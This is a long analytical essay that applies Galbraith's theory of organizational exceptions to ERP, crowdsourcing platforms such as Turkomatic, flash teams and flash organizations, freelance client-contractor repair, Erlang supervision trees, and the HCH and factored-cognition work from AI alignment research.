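A deeper problem is that ERP fits both sides of the distinction, because it can show plant managers the company's stocks and orders and also show headquarters what those managers are doing. Bloom and colleagues cite survey evidence that ERP mainly makes information easier to acquire. In a company that used it mainly to watch its plants, ERP might have the opposite effect on who decides. They also acknowledge that incentives and coordination may affect who decides, though they think how easily people can get information matters more.

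If they are right, a vertical information system may increase an organization's capacity to process information, as Galbraith said, but not necessarily by helping the people at the top. In his own example, SABRE, American Airlines put every booking into one system, so a clerk in any city could see whether a flight had a free seat and sell it without asking anyone.

The overloaded office has the same choice. If its new system showed the history of each case to the forty workers instead of the manager, those who lacked only a fact could settle the case themselves. If half of the exceptions needed only a missing fact, the manager's load would fall from 10 hours to 5, as before. But if the office installed a fast messaging system, workers might start to ask about cases they used to settle alone.

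Workers with better information still need the authority to act on it. ERP may give a machine-shop foreman the wider view that Galbraith thought only a higher manager had, but the foreman can't decide whose order should wait unless someone has given him that right. Bloom and colleagues' results suggest that companies with ERP often do give plant managers such rights, but the study measured who could make certain kinds of decision, not what happened to individual exceptions.

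### The missing counts

Most of these studies observed organizations at only one point in time. Huber (1986), in *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval*, complained of the "independent, cross-sectional studies that pervade the field" and said that most studies of organization design had small samples and too little variety among the organizations. He was proposing a larger research program, so he had a reason to stress these criticisms, but they apply well to Lawrence and Lorsch's ten companies and Katz and Tushman's single laboratory.

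Observing each organization only once is a particular problem when testing a theory about how organizations adjust. If they change their structure slowly, a researcher may find a bureaucracy that suited last year's work, or a matrix that managers set up for a project that has since become routine. Both would weaken the measured relation between uncertainty and structure, even if Galbraith were right about the structures organizations eventually adopt.

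Measuring uncertainty is difficult too. Many researchers asked the people they studied to describe their own tasks. Those people know the work best, but their answers also depend on how the organization treats them. A new clerk with a poor manual might call a job unpredictable when an experienced colleague finds it routine. By Galbraith's definition, the clerk does face more uncertainty, because the clerk has less information. But this is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how the task affects the structure, because the structure has already affected the measure.

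The most serious gap is that these researchers mostly measured communication, structure or decision rights, and did not measure exceptions. Finding more meetings in uncertain work does not show that exceptions became more common or that they overloaded a manager. The meetings might be a response to overload, or people doing such work might have more to discuss.

Counting exceptions takes a lot of work but is possible, as Tucker and Edmondson's study of nurses showed. In a similar study of Galbraith's theory, researchers would follow units with different levels of uncertainty and record who noticed each exception, who settled it, how long that took and whether the decision caused trouble elsewhere. They would also need to find exceptions that workers never recognized, perhaps by checking a sample of finished work.

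Recent research has mostly taken other directions. Joseph and Sengul (2025), in *Organization design: current insights and future research directions*, reviewed 350 articles that leading management journals published from 2000 to 2023. They count Galbraith's information-processing view among the field's foundations. Contingency theory became less popular in the decades after the 1970s, though they report that studies continue to support it in various settings. They describe the current literature as highly fragmented, because researchers differ in what they take an organization to be, which design choices they study and how they expect people to behave.

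Some of the reviewed studies do not fit the simple version of the theory. Sine, Mitsuhashi and Kirsch found that new ventures in turbulent, emerging industries performed better with more formal rules and more specialized roles, whereas the older view would have recommended fewer. A possible reason is that a new venture starts with almost no structure, so its first few rules may prevent a great deal of confusion. The same rules could easily hurt performance in a large bureaucracy.

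Joseph and Sengul cite work by Karim and colleagues showing that companies combine and rearrange their units more when their industry is growing, and delay doing so when it is turbulent, while they work out what the new conditions require. If reorganizing takes a lot of managers' attention, overloaded organizations may be the least able to make the changes they need.

Toyota's experience shows how hard it is to identify overload from poor results alone. When the company began to pursue rapid growth, quality at its plants fell. Camuffo and Wilhelm traced this to hurried hiring and global expansion, which led to poor training and high staff turnover, so plants struggled to follow Toyota's production system. This looks like the drop in performance that Galbraith predicted when an organization takes on more than it can process, but giving managers more time to settle exceptions would have done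 little for workers who had never learned the rules properly.

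## Crowd work with and without someone in charge

Online labor platforms let researchers study the parts of a hierarchy separately. They can hire strangers who have no manager or colleagues, then give them a plan, an editor or a whole chain of command. The software also records who changed what, which few of the older field studies could do. Researchers have tried several such arrangements since 2011, but they have rarely tried two arrangements on the same job.

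### Workers who split their own tasks

Turkomatic was an attempt to let a crowd write its own workflow. Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann first presented it in 2011 and described it more fully in *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic* (2012). A requester entered a job in ordinary language, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for microtasks, decided how to divide it.

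The algorithm is recursive. It offers a worker a task at a price. If the task is small enough to do for that price, the worker does it. If it isn't, the worker splits it into subtasks, and the algorithm offers those to other workers, who have the same choice. Once workers have finished all the pieces, others combine the results.

Suppose a requester wants a plan for a family's weekend in Chicago. The first worker might split the job into finding a hotel, choosing sights and planning meals, and the worker who gets the sights might split them again by day. If the first worker's instructions don't mention that the children are three and five, the people choosing Sunday's museums won't know, and they can make sensible choices that don't fit the rest of the plan.

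Unsupervised workers had trouble with this kind of planning, according to 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a set of study notes that appears to summarize the 2012 paper. Some runs went badly off course. According to the notes, workers who arrived late in such a run sometimes tried to repair it. In several cases, workers who disliked the plan they had received also emailed the researchers to suggest improvements.

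The emails are useful evidence about upward referral. Turkomatic gave workers no way to refer a problem to anyone, so these workers had to find the people in charge themselves. They noticed an exception and reported it for no extra pay, whereas the nurses Tucker and Edmondson studied seldom reported the exceptions they met. But the emails came only from workers who cared enough to write. Others may have followed a plan they thought was bad, or abandoned the task.

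Planning succeeded on a wider range of tasks when the researchers recruited more knowledgeable workers and let the requester review and edit the plan as it grew. The requester could then give feedback and have workers redo failed subtasks. According to 1Cademy, the requester's involvement helped because workers who plan without the requester have a limited understanding of what the requester wants, whereas a designer and a client normally work toward a solution together.

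One of these changes supplies facts, and the other supplies the requester's preferences. A knowledgeable worker may know that a museum closes on Mondays, but only the requester can say whether the family would rather see a ballgame. Workers who lack a fact can get it from a better-informed colleague, but adding colleagues won't tell them what the requester prefers. The requester is the handler in this arrangement because the job is the requester's own.

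A requester who edits the plan saves effort before the work begins but has to monitor the work while it is under way. For illustration, if a job splits into 15 subtasks and the requester spends two minutes on each, the job takes half an hour of the requester's time, and sixteen such jobs fill an eight-hour day. That much supervision would defeat the purpose of using a crowd to avoid managing people.

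1Cademy's notes suggest that it might be more effective to let motivated workers use the requester's editing tools themselves instead. *Flash Organizations* (2017), a later Stanford paper by Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, is less hopeful. It uses Turkomatic as an example of how workers who change a plan without enough context can make inconsistent or illogical changes. Both views could be right, because noticing a problem, as the workers who emailed did, takes less knowledge of the whole job than fixing it.

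*Subcontracting Microwork* (2017), by Morris, Bigham and colleagues, proposed that platforms let a worker who has accepted a task pass parts of it to others. That worker would still have to deliver the whole result, whereas a worker who splits a task in Turkomatic has no further responsibility for it. Subcontractors would therefore have someone one level up with a reason to answer their questions, though that person may know little more than they do about what the requester wants.

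### Fixed plans for experts

The Stanford group's first attempt kept the workflow but replaced microtask workers with paid experts. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues (2014) built teams from "blocks". One or more experts carry out each block, which is a task with a set input, instructions and a set output. The requester joins blocks so that the output of one becomes the input of the next.

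One such team turned a rough sketch of an idea into a tested software prototype in about a day. A designer drew a simple mockup, a researcher listed its usability problems and the designer revised it. A developer then built a working prototype, which went through a user study and another revision. These steps follow a standard design process, so the requester could write them down beforehand.

Foundry, the web platform that ran these teams, handled one common exception automatically. If a block ran late, Foundry emailed the expert responsible for it a form for entering a new finishing time, then recalculated the later start times and notified the people affected. That expert also acted as a temporary manager within the block, keeping the work on time and settling disagreements. The requester could answer questions in a chat, or pause the process, change the plan and restart it. So flash teams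 had someone in charge, but Retelny and colleagues wanted that person to do as little managing as possible.

Retelny and colleagues compared flash teams, which follow a fixed plan, with teams that organized themselves. According to their presentation, the flash teams took 13 hours 2 minutes of work and the self-managed teams took 23 hours 47 minutes. The comparison involved six teams and 22 experts, and the p-value was 0.05, right at the usual threshold. This is one of the few direct comparisons in this literature, and it favors the fixed plan, but the job had well-known steps and was therefore well suited to one.

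In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine studied 22 workers in six web-development teams and found that workflows helped the workers coordinate but often kept them from changing their plans when they needed to. The 2014 comparison had the same numbers of workers and teams, so the two publications may not be independent evidence.

1Cademy's *Workflows Encode the Best Practices* (2021), apparently notes on the 2017 study, compares workflows with role-based teams, whose members have jobs such as designer or developer and arrange the work among themselves. Workflows left less room for error. Role-based teams made inconsistent plans, did things in a poor order and missed essential steps that a workflow would have included.

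The workflows did worse when something unexpected happened. If someone early in the sequence dropped out, everyone later had to wait for a replacement. A worker's early design decision could also turn out to be incompatible with a later step, and nobody caught it because people seldom worked at the same time. According to 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), workers could not carry out a better solution even when they found one. The workflow also encouraged them to think about their own step instead of the final product.

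These workers could often recognize an exception and sometimes knew what to do about it, but they lacked permission to act or a person who could give it. Some of them might have needed only a colleague's agreement. For example, a developer and a designer who both prefer a simpler menu can settle the matter between them, as long as nobody else has started building the old one.

1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists several ways of giving workers more say. Workers who think the task design needs to change could press a "panic button", which would refer the exception upward to a hired project manager, who would respond. They could also send faulty work back to an earlier stage, so that the exception goes to the person who made it. Returning the work takes less effort if the earlier worker made a mistake, but it helps little if that worker correctly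 followed instructions that were wrong.

Dropping the workflow altogether leaves people with more to coordinate during the work. *Cooperation in the Gig Economy* (2023), a study of freelancers on the platform Upwork, summarizes earlier research as showing that roles with little specified beforehand make it easier to adapt but greatly increase this need for coordination. This is Galbraith's trade-off again, since people later have to exchange the information that the plan left out.

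Valentine and colleagues at Stanford first tried flash teams, which follow a fixed plan, on more open-ended projects. The teams kept failing because nobody could break the goals down completely in advance. The researchers had helped invent flash teams and had good reason to want them to work, which makes their report of failure more believable. But they mention it only briefly and don't say how many teams failed.

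### How a flash organization works

Flash organizations, which replaced the failed pilot, keep the online experts but give them roles and a hierarchy instead of a fixed sequence of steps. The idea comes from film crews and disaster response teams, where people who have never met can work together because each knows what a camera operator or a firefighter does.

The leader creates a role in Foundry, such as web developer, and links it to skills listed on Upwork. Foundry emails a panel of workers who have passed a test in that skill, which usually took one to three hours. The first qualified person in the queue has ten minutes to read the details and accept. The new member starts work after a guided introduction of less than five minutes. Hiring this way took a median of about 14 minutes, compared with 15 hours when leaders interviewed candidates themselves.

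The roles form a tree, with the leader at the top, team leads below and workers at the bottom. When a worker submits a finished task, Foundry alerts the level above, where someone accepts it or returns it with comments. Someone therefore checks every task, even when the worker noticed nothing wrong. The referral models discussed earlier didn't allow for mistakes that workers don't notice. Checking every task is a direct way to look for them, though it takes a lot of work.

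Exceptions that require a change of plan go through a *change request*, Foundry's version of the pull request in software development. Any member can copy the current structure of the organization and edit the copy, for example by adding a task, a role or a whole team. Foundry highlights the differences and sends them one level up for review. It also posts an alert in a chat channel that everyone can read, so that other members can comment. If the reviewer approves the change, Foundry merges it into the live plan, hires anyone it requires and notifies the people affected.

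Two people may change the same thing at once. A worker might extend the deadline of a task that the leader has just deleted. Foundry merges compatible changes and leaves the rest for the reviewer to resolve.

Under the change request, anyone can propose a change to the plan, but only someone higher in the hierarchy can approve it. This separates the knowledge needed to suggest a change from the authority to make it. Valentine and colleagues also considered two simpler arrangements. They could let every member change the plan directly, but people who disagreed might keep undoing each other's edits. Letting only the leader change it might keep good ideas from below out of the plan.

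Galbraith wanted an exception to reach the first manager who could see all the units it affects, but Foundry sends every request one level up, whatever it affects. A team lead might approve a new login screen without realizing that it means three more days of work for the back-end team, which builds the databases and servers behind it. That team can object in the public channel, but only if somebody is reading it.

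### Three projects

Valentine and colleagues recruited three leaders from outside their research group and gave each a budget and six weeks. None was an expert in crowd work. The researchers helped with the software when necessary but made no organizational decisions.

A medical student led the first project, an app that lets ambulance crews send details of a trauma patient to the hospital before they arrive. The app's developers soon found they needed a back end to continue, and the leader hired three back-end developers in 17, 27 and 60 minutes. Later, tests with local users showed that the app needed a redesign to handle the most severe cases. The leader sketched a new version, and team leads turned his sketches into change requests for 15 more tasks.

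He also worried about HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health information. Upwork had no workers with expertise in it, so he hired a web security engineer in Cairo to learn the law and put the engineer in touch with the university's compliance officer. In this case, nobody at any level of the organization knew the answer, so the leader paid someone to find it.

The makers of a storytelling card game led the second project. They hired twelve poets to write a short verse for each card, then realized they wanted a consistent tone and hired another poet to review the verses. Each verse could be good on its own, so only someone reading the whole deck could see the problem. With the deadline near, the leaders decided to add a mobile app and a website. They, their team leads and workers submitted more than 50 changes to get both built within a week.

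The third project, led by an employee of the consulting firm Accenture, was a web portal for planning client workshops. The back-end team's lead struggled to plan, so the project leader gave the planning to another member and let the back-end lead keep coding. User feedback then changed the requirements and delayed the project, and the front-end team switched to the AngularJS programming framework. When one of the developers who knew AngularJS had a family emergency, the project leader used Foundry to request replacements. He eventually feared missing his budget and schedule, and the teams reduced what they planned to deliver.

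All three organizations finished within six weeks. Each leader was satisfied, and three independent experts in the relevant field judged each product acceptable. The projects cost $89,445 in total and involved 93 workers, including 22 team leads, in 24 teams. They completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours.

### Who asked for changes

The organizations made 566 changes to their plans through change requests, almost one for each task they completed and about one for every six hours of work. The table shows who the changes came from, with counts calculated from the percentages that Valentine and colleagues give for each project.

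| Project | Changes | Leaders | Team leads | Other members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance app | 335 | 24 | 311 | 0 |
| Card game | 113 | 24 | 54 | 35 |
| Workshop portal | 118 | 79 | 21 | 18 |
| Total | 566 | 127 (22.4%) | 386 (68.2%) | 53 (9.4%) |

In their text, Valentine and colleagues attribute 9.4% of the changes to leaders and 22.4% to ordinary members, but their project figures imply the reverse. The project figures add up exactly, so the text probably swaps the two groups. As written, the text makes ordinary members look more than twice as active as they seem to have been.

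Ordinary workers may have noticed more than a tenth of the exceptions. The figures show only who submitted a change, so they leave out workers who told the team lead about a problem. The developers found that the ambulance app needed a back end, though no ordinary member of that project is recorded as submitting a change. Valentine and colleagues also describe a marketer on the project who proposed a better web page and submitted four changes to add it. He was presumably a team lead, or else the count of changes by ordinary members is wrong.

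The number of changes also differs from the number of exceptions. The redesign of the ambulance app was one exception that created 15 tasks. Other changes, such as the mobile app for the card game, were simply a leader's new idea. Leaders had nobody above them to review their own changes, so more than a fifth of all changes, and two thirds of those in the workshop portal, involved no upward referral.

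The median was four changes a day in each organization. If a reviewer spent 30 minutes on each, as the manager in the office example did with exceptions, that would take 2 hours a day, and several people shared the reviewing. Each organization also had about five finished tasks a day to check. The busiest periods would have been harder. The card game had fifty changes in its final week, or about seven a day, which would have taken three and a half hours a day to review while the leaders were also trying to finish the game.

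Workers handled some problems without referring them upward. As the changes became smaller, such as bug fixes, they found little reason to update the formal task list. They watched for bugs, claimed them and patched them among themselves. A typical bug was probably easy to recognize, and the worker who claimed it already had permission to fix it, so requiring approval for each one would mainly have slowed the work.

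Some workers had the opposite complaint. They felt that leaders were relying on easy changes instead of thinking the plan through, and wished they had planned more carefully and made fewer and smaller changes. Changing the plan takes little effort for a leader who can hire a new team in 15 minutes, but more for the people who have to redo their work. Exceptions can thus come from leaders as well as from the workers below them.

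The project shows that a crowd with a hierarchy can finish open-ended work, but not that the hierarchy was necessary, because Valentine and colleagues had no comparison group. They acknowledged that a field deployment is worse at isolating causes than a randomized experiment. The same 93 people with the same money and a shared chat might have done as well without any formal review. The failed pilot can't serve as a control group because flash organizations differed from it in both hiring and hierarchy, and either difference could explain the better results.

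The standard of success was also fairly lenient. The reviewers asked whether each product met its goal and was at least average for a project of its size. The workshop portal's goal had already been lowered by then. Accenture helped fund the research and one of its employees led the portal project, but that gives no particular reason to doubt the counts.

### When the client is the handler

Most online freelance work involves just a client and a contractor, without a larger hierarchy of roles. The client is in charge but often understands the work less well than the contractor. In *How Client Managers Maintain Control Through Collaborative Repair*, Rahman and Valentine studied what happens when such a project goes wrong.

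The researchers obtained all the messages from 84 software projects on a large freelance platform, each with a different client and contractor. They randomly chose 42 completed projects and 42 that the client or contractor had canceled. They also interviewed clients and contractors and read discussion boards where contractors explained their behavior.

Every project had unexpected events, in which the contractor did something the client did not expect that changed the work, its timing or its budget. Most of these events were of two kinds, and some projects had both.

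| | Completed (42) | Canceled (42) |
|---|---|---|
| Client surprised by the quality of the work | 27 | 20 |
| Client found the contractor unresponsive | 23 | 25 |

A lack of exceptions therefore doesn't explain why the completed projects succeeded, and neither does more careful preparation. Some clients spent a long time clarifying the details at the start and their projects failed anyway, while others said little and their projects went well. Planning may still be useful, but it didn't prevent the surprises that mattered on these projects.

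Rahman and Valentine found that completed projects differed from the others in what clients did next. The platform let clients withhold payment, give a bad public rating, replace the contractor or file a formal dispute. When clients threatened or used these measures to force contractors to comply, the conflict usually got worse or the contractor stopped responding, and the project ended. Clients on completed projects mostly did what Rahman and Valentine call *collaborative repair*. They and the contractor worked out how each had understood the situation and agreed on new expectations.

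A contractor might deliver an app whose search function doesn't work. A client who knows little about programming may see this as evidence of incompetence and refuse to pay, while the contractor may see an ordinary first version with a bug that will take an hour to fix. If the client asks what happened, the two may discover that they disagreed about what "finished" meant. The bug is an exception only for the client, because the contractor has seen many first versions and has a routine for handling such problems.

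In Galbraith's account, the worker meets something unfamiliar and the handler knows how to deal with it. Here the handler is surprised instead, and needs information from below to decide sensibly. The authority to settle a case was not enough, and using it too soon seems to have cut off that information.

The study has a serious problem with cause and effect, however. Clients might turn to threats because a project is already hopeless. If a contractor has not replied for three weeks, the client has nobody to repair things with. Rahman and Valentine point out that both groups of projects had similar kinds of trouble, but a contractor who is a day late and one who has disappeared can both count as unresponsive. A convincing test would have to compare projects where the trouble was equally bad before the client reacted.

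The researchers usefully hid the outcome from themselves while they coded the messages, but this can't have worked perfectly, since a conversation that ends in a formal dispute reveals the outcome. They also measured only whether projects were completed, not the software's quality or cost. A client who patiently repaired the relationship might still have paid too much for mediocre software.

Filing a dispute is also the closest the platform has to referring an exception upward, since it brings in someone above both the client and the contractor. Rahman and Valentine classed it as coercive, and it was associated with failure, though presumably this is partly because people file disputes mostly when everything else has failed. In an ordinary firm, they explain, the executives who settle a dispute have an interest in the work and in the people doing it. The platform employs neither side. A higher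 level can handle exceptions poorly if it knows little about the work and has no stake in finishing it.

### Which remedies these systems used

The table matches each system with the closest of Galbraith's four remedies. These matches are interpretations, and some systems could reasonably fit a different remedy.

| System | Who could change the plan | Closest remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Turkomatic without supervision | Each worker, for the piece in hand | Slack by default, as poorer results |
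| Turkomatic with an editing requester | The requester | Vertical information system |
| Flash teams | The requester | Self-contained units, vertical information system |
| Flash organizations | Any member, with approval from one level up | All four |
| Client and contractor | Both, by agreement | Lateral relations, slack |

Turkomatic's live view of the plan gave more information to the requester, who still made the decisions. In flash teams, Foundry reported delays and calculated the new schedule, so it took over part of the decision. Each block was self-contained in that its experts had their own instructions and a person responsible for the result. But each block depended on the one before it, so blocks only loosely resemble Galbraith's product divisions.

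Flash organizations used the widest mix of Galbraith's strategies. Foundry's shared timeline and alerts formed a vertical information system, and the workers who patched bugs together used lateral relations. The poet who reviewed the other twelve had something like an integrating role. The workshop portal's team created slack by cutting back its plans. Most teams grouped people by skill, such as design, front end or testing, so they were not self-contained. The team that built the card game's app came closer, because its lead could create roles to design, test and produce the whole product.

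Repair between a client and a contractor is harder to classify. It resembles direct contact, but the client pays the contractor and can end the contract. If they agree on a later date or a smaller product, they also create slack. Repair seems to work because the client temporarily treats the contractor as a colleague.

Galbraith took the organization's staff largely as given and asked how they should share information, so on-demand hiring doesn't fit any of his four remedies well. A flash organization can hire someone who has some of the information it lacks, as the student did with the engineer in Cairo, and this directly narrows the gap that Galbraith called task uncertainty. The flash organizations took about 14 minutes to hire someone, compared with 14 to 25 days in traditional firms. But the new members' skills did not always fit the job, and leaders often rehired people they already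 knew for new tasks, which avoided having to introduce a stranger to the project.

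## Recursive delegation in theory

Turkomatic let workers split a task but gave them no way to send it back. Any system of recursive delegation needs a way to handle subtasks whose instructions are wrong. Suppose a company is considering leaving its warehouse in Leeds, and someone asks a worker what rent the company pays there. She finds that the company bought the building two years ago and pays no rent.

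She has four options. She can answer "£0" anyway. She can fail, reporting only that she has no answer. She can split the question again, perhaps by having one person search the leases and another the bank statements, which puts more effort into the same wrong question. Or she can send it back to whoever set it and explain that the company owns the building.

### How programs pass errors up

A large program is also a task split into subtasks. It consists of functions, pieces of code that each do one job and call other functions to do parts of it. Suppose an online shop's program calls a function to price an order in euros. That function calls another to look up the exchange rate, but the rate service doesn't respond. In many programming languages, the lookup function then raises an exception. The system looks for a handler, code for dealing with this kind of error, first in the lookup function,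 then in the function that called it, and so on up the chain. The nearest handler runs, and might retry the lookup, substitute yesterday's rate, or stop the order and show the customer a message. If there is no handler in the chain, the program stops.

The best place for the handler depends on what the response requires. The lookup function can retry, but whether yesterday's rate will do depends on what the rate is for. An old rate may be fine for displaying a price but unacceptable for a large currency trade.

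In his doctoral thesis on the programming language Erlang, Armstrong (2003) distinguished exceptions from errors. An exception occurs when the system running the program has no way to continue, and an error occurs when the programmer doesn't know what to do. A missing file may raise an exception, but it isn't an error if the programmer wrote code to handle it. Galbraith's exceptions are closer to Armstrong's errors, since both are cases that nobody planned for.

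Armstrong's example is a program that translates commands into numbers for a microprocessor. The specification defines "load" as 1 and "store" as 2 but doesn't define "jump". Armstrong argued that the program should raise an exception for "jump", and complained that many programmers instead use gaps in a specification for "creative guess-work". If nobody guesses, every exception reveals a gap in the specification that someone can fix.

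Another of Armstrong's rules is that a program should follow its specification, even where the specification is silly. The program therefore stops when it meets a gap in the specification, but not when it meets a clear mistake. The question about the rent contains a mistake of this kind, and a program could return zero without raising an exception. Armstrong also recommended turning requirements into checks that run during the work, such as a time limit that catches a function stuck in an endless loop. A check that the rent is above zero would catch the mistake about the warehouse, but only if somebody had thought to write it.

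### Supervision trees

An Erlang program consists of many small processes that interact only by exchanging messages. If one failed, Armstrong wanted another to handle it, partly because the whole computer might have failed, and then only a different computer could respond. He therefore separated workers, which do the job, from supervisors, which monitor workers and can restart them. Erlang's *Supervision Principles* explains that a supervisor can also monitor other supervisors, forming a supervision tree.

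How many workers a supervisor restarts after a failure depends on whether the workers rely on one another. An "OR" supervisor restarts only the worker that failed. An "AND" supervisor stops and restarts all of them, because the others may have relied on the one that failed. This can take many more runs. If 100 workers each have a 1% chance of failing at random, an OR supervisor needs about 101 worker runs on average to get every worker's part done. An AND supervisor that finds failures only at the end of each round needs about 273, because all 100 workers succeed in the same round only 37% of the time.

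If restarting doesn't work, the system can try a simpler task. *Let It Crash* (2014) adds that a supervisor may stop other processes or crash itself, which leaves the problem to the supervisor above. Armstrong described the system as a hierarchy of tasks that become less ambitious as things go wrong, until the aim is mainly to prevent damage. Galbraith would have called this slack, because the system copes by lowering its performance.

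These supervisors are very different from the experts in Garicano's model, who can help because they know more than the workers. Armstrong observed that error-correcting code is often general enough to use in many applications. Fritchie (2003), in *Let some other process fix the error (Long)*, pointed out that a standard Erlang supervisor makes very little use of the reason for a failure. Restarting can still work, as unplugging a router often does, because it returns the system to a known state. In a doctoral thesis on this approach, Candea showed that restarting small components at the slightest hint of failure, without diagnosis, kept a system available more of the time, even when many alarms were false.

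But restarting doesn't fix wrong instructions. Announcing his thesis, *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, Armstrong wrote that running copies protects against hardware errors but copying faulty software doesn't help at all. Likewise, a hundred workers given the same faulty question about the rent will all answer "£0".

Armstrong's design therefore also records the reason for each failure in a log that survives a crash, so someone can correct the program later. The supervisors keep the rest of the system running in the meantime, but a person outside the tree has to fix the specification. In a conference talk, Armstrong (2017) advised programmers to identify the "error kernel", the part of a system that must be correct. The top supervisor presumably belongs to it, since no supervisor above it can correct its mistakes.

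### Humans consulting HCH

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a thought experiment in which the supervisors and workers are all the same person. Imagine that Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh is then consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". If Amp(*M*) stands for a person who can put questions to a system *M*, then

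*HCH = Amp(HCH).*

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) explains why this interests alignment researchers. Training a model to imitate a person who can consult it, then repeating the training with the improved model, approaches HCH in the limit. Researchers hope such a system would be easier to make safe because people would do all the thinking. The pure version of the tree has no lowest level, but any real imitation needs one that answers without help.

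HCH also removes many of the problems of real organizations. The copies have the same abilities and values, so none of them hides bad news to protect a career, unlike some employees in the studies of silence. They differ only in what they have been told, so a copy answering a question may not know why another copy asked it.

In the basic version, a copy receives a question, returns an answer and disappears. In a variant called strong HCH, the asker can send the same copy more messages, so a subordinate can reply with a question of its own. Messages can also direct the recipient to other copies.

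Suppose the first copy of Hugh is asked whether the company should move from Leeds to a warehouse in York that rents for £90,000 a year. He asks a second copy which site costs less, and the second asks a third what rent the company pays in Leeds.

In the one-way tree, the third copy answers "£0", the second concludes that Leeds costs less, and the first advises the company to stay. Each answer is reasonable given the question, but the advice is wrong. By staying, the company gives up the £120,000 a year it could earn by letting the Leeds building. Moving would leave it £30,000 a year better off, ignoring the cost of the move.

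In the two-way tree, the third copy replies that the company owns the building and asks what the figure is for. The second copy says it is for comparing the sites, so the third finds out what similar buildings rent for and answers "£120,000". The second copy concludes that York costs less, and the first advises the company to move. The second copy has handled the exception, so the first never needs to hear about it.

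A one-way tree can sometimes get the same result. The third copy could answer "nothing, because we own the building", and the second could then put a better question to a fresh copy. But the third would have to see that ownership matters without knowing why anyone is asking, and the question would have to allow an answer that is more than a number. The fresh copy would also have to read everything again.

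Two-way communication has risks. If one subordinate keeps its memory through a long exchange, its superior may end up leaving it the whole job, which is then no longer split into small pieces that are easy to check. Bad messages can also spread up the tree. A copy near the bottom might return a false but persuasive argument and claim that the person at the top urgently needs to hear it. Every copy who finds it persuasive will pass it on. *An overview of 11 proposals* mentions this kind of "memetic selection", in which ideas spread because they are catchy, as something to keep out of HCH. A rule that exceptions must go up would make this harder.

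### Ought's trials with people

Ought, a research organization that worked on using machine learning to support deliberation, tried something like HCH with human participants. Its *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as solving hard problems through small, mostly context-free contributions from people who "don't know the big picture".

In late 2018, Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, using a web application called Mosaic. In all but one session, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, by splitting them into sub-questions. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so participants finished only a few.

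Ought responded by adding "oracles", participants with the full background and unlimited time who answered some sub-questions directly. The oracles saved time on questions that clearly could be split and left the more interesting ones to the other participants, so they didn't handle exceptions. Participants also disagreed about whether someone who couldn't make good use of the time for a subtask should return that time or use it up. Returning the time would be a simple way of sending a subtask back, but Ought had not yet found a rule that everyone consistently followed.

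A second experiment, Relay, passed programming puzzles along a chain instead of down a tree. Each person worked for 10 minutes and left notes and code for the next. Ought counted 98 users, who made 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved four of the problems. Some participants introduced bugs that later ones had trouble finding. In the longest chain, of 41 people, a one-line bug remained at the end. But participants varied widely in skill, and some could not have solved the puzzles alone, so missing context did not explain all the failures.

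Ought (2020) then tested more directly whether people could judge part of an argument without seeing the rest. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with short quotes. A second expert added quotes that counted against the subclaims. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true. If the judges' combined rating for any step was too low, the whole claim counted as false.

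Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With a full tree of evidence and one way of combining the ratings, they accepted 9 of 25 false claims and rejected 12 of 24 true ones. Under settings that Ought chose afterwards to avoid accepting false claims, they accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 true ones. So the method could detect some bad arguments, but its accuracy depended heavily on the settings.

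In 8 of the 9 trees where judges accepted a false claim, they had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. But he was pleased by the film's artistic take on history. The second expert had read the whole review but could reply only with quotes, and no quote stated the flaw.

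Ambiguous quotes caused similar trouble. One quote supported a claim that a film was about high-school activists by calling them "rich kids angry at their parents". The review mentions elsewhere that one of them is a college graduate, but such clues were scattered through perhaps 5,000 characters of text and were hard to fit into a quote of about 200. If the judge could have asked how old the activists were, they might have rejected the claim immediately.

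Ought suggested simpler steps, larger trees, better instructions and rebuttals in the experts' own words. Simpler steps and larger trees improve the decomposition, while the rebuttals let someone with more context explain what is wrong. Ought had not yet tried these changes, and did not compare the judges in its trials with judges who could ask questions. The trials therefore show that missing context caused errors, but not how many of those errors a handler would have prevented.

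### Better decomposition or a handler

One position is that a well-designed tree does not need handlers. If each subtask includes everything its worker needs, and someone can check each result locally, workers don't have to refer anything back up. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), which describes a way to train AI systems on such decompositions, argues that it is realistic to assume complex real-world tasks can be split this way. On this view, handlers seem necessary only until the questions are better written.

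This works for tasks that follow complete rules. Ought's Derek Elkins showed this with lambda calculus, a small formal language that can express any computation. He worked through two short expressions by answering questions about them, and the software could then evaluate all later expressions automatically, because the rules he had used covered every possible case. Random failures don't necessarily need a handler with much knowledge either, because a local restart may be enough.

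The opposing position is that only the level that set a subtask can see that it was the wrong one. The warehouse example shows why this can be true even if the worker is perfectly competent. Suppose two people ask about the rent in the same words. One is filling in a tax return and needs "£0", while the other is comparing two sites and needs "£120,000". A worker who sees only the question cannot tell which answer is useful. A local check would accept "£0" in both cases, because it correctly answers the question as written.

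The setter could avoid this by stating the purpose, but each level's purpose depends on the level above. The company may want to compare sites because its deliveries are late, in which case the cheaper site may be the wrong choice. If every question included all this background, workers would spend much of their time reading it, and the subtasks would no longer be small. The setter also can't know in advance which parts will matter.

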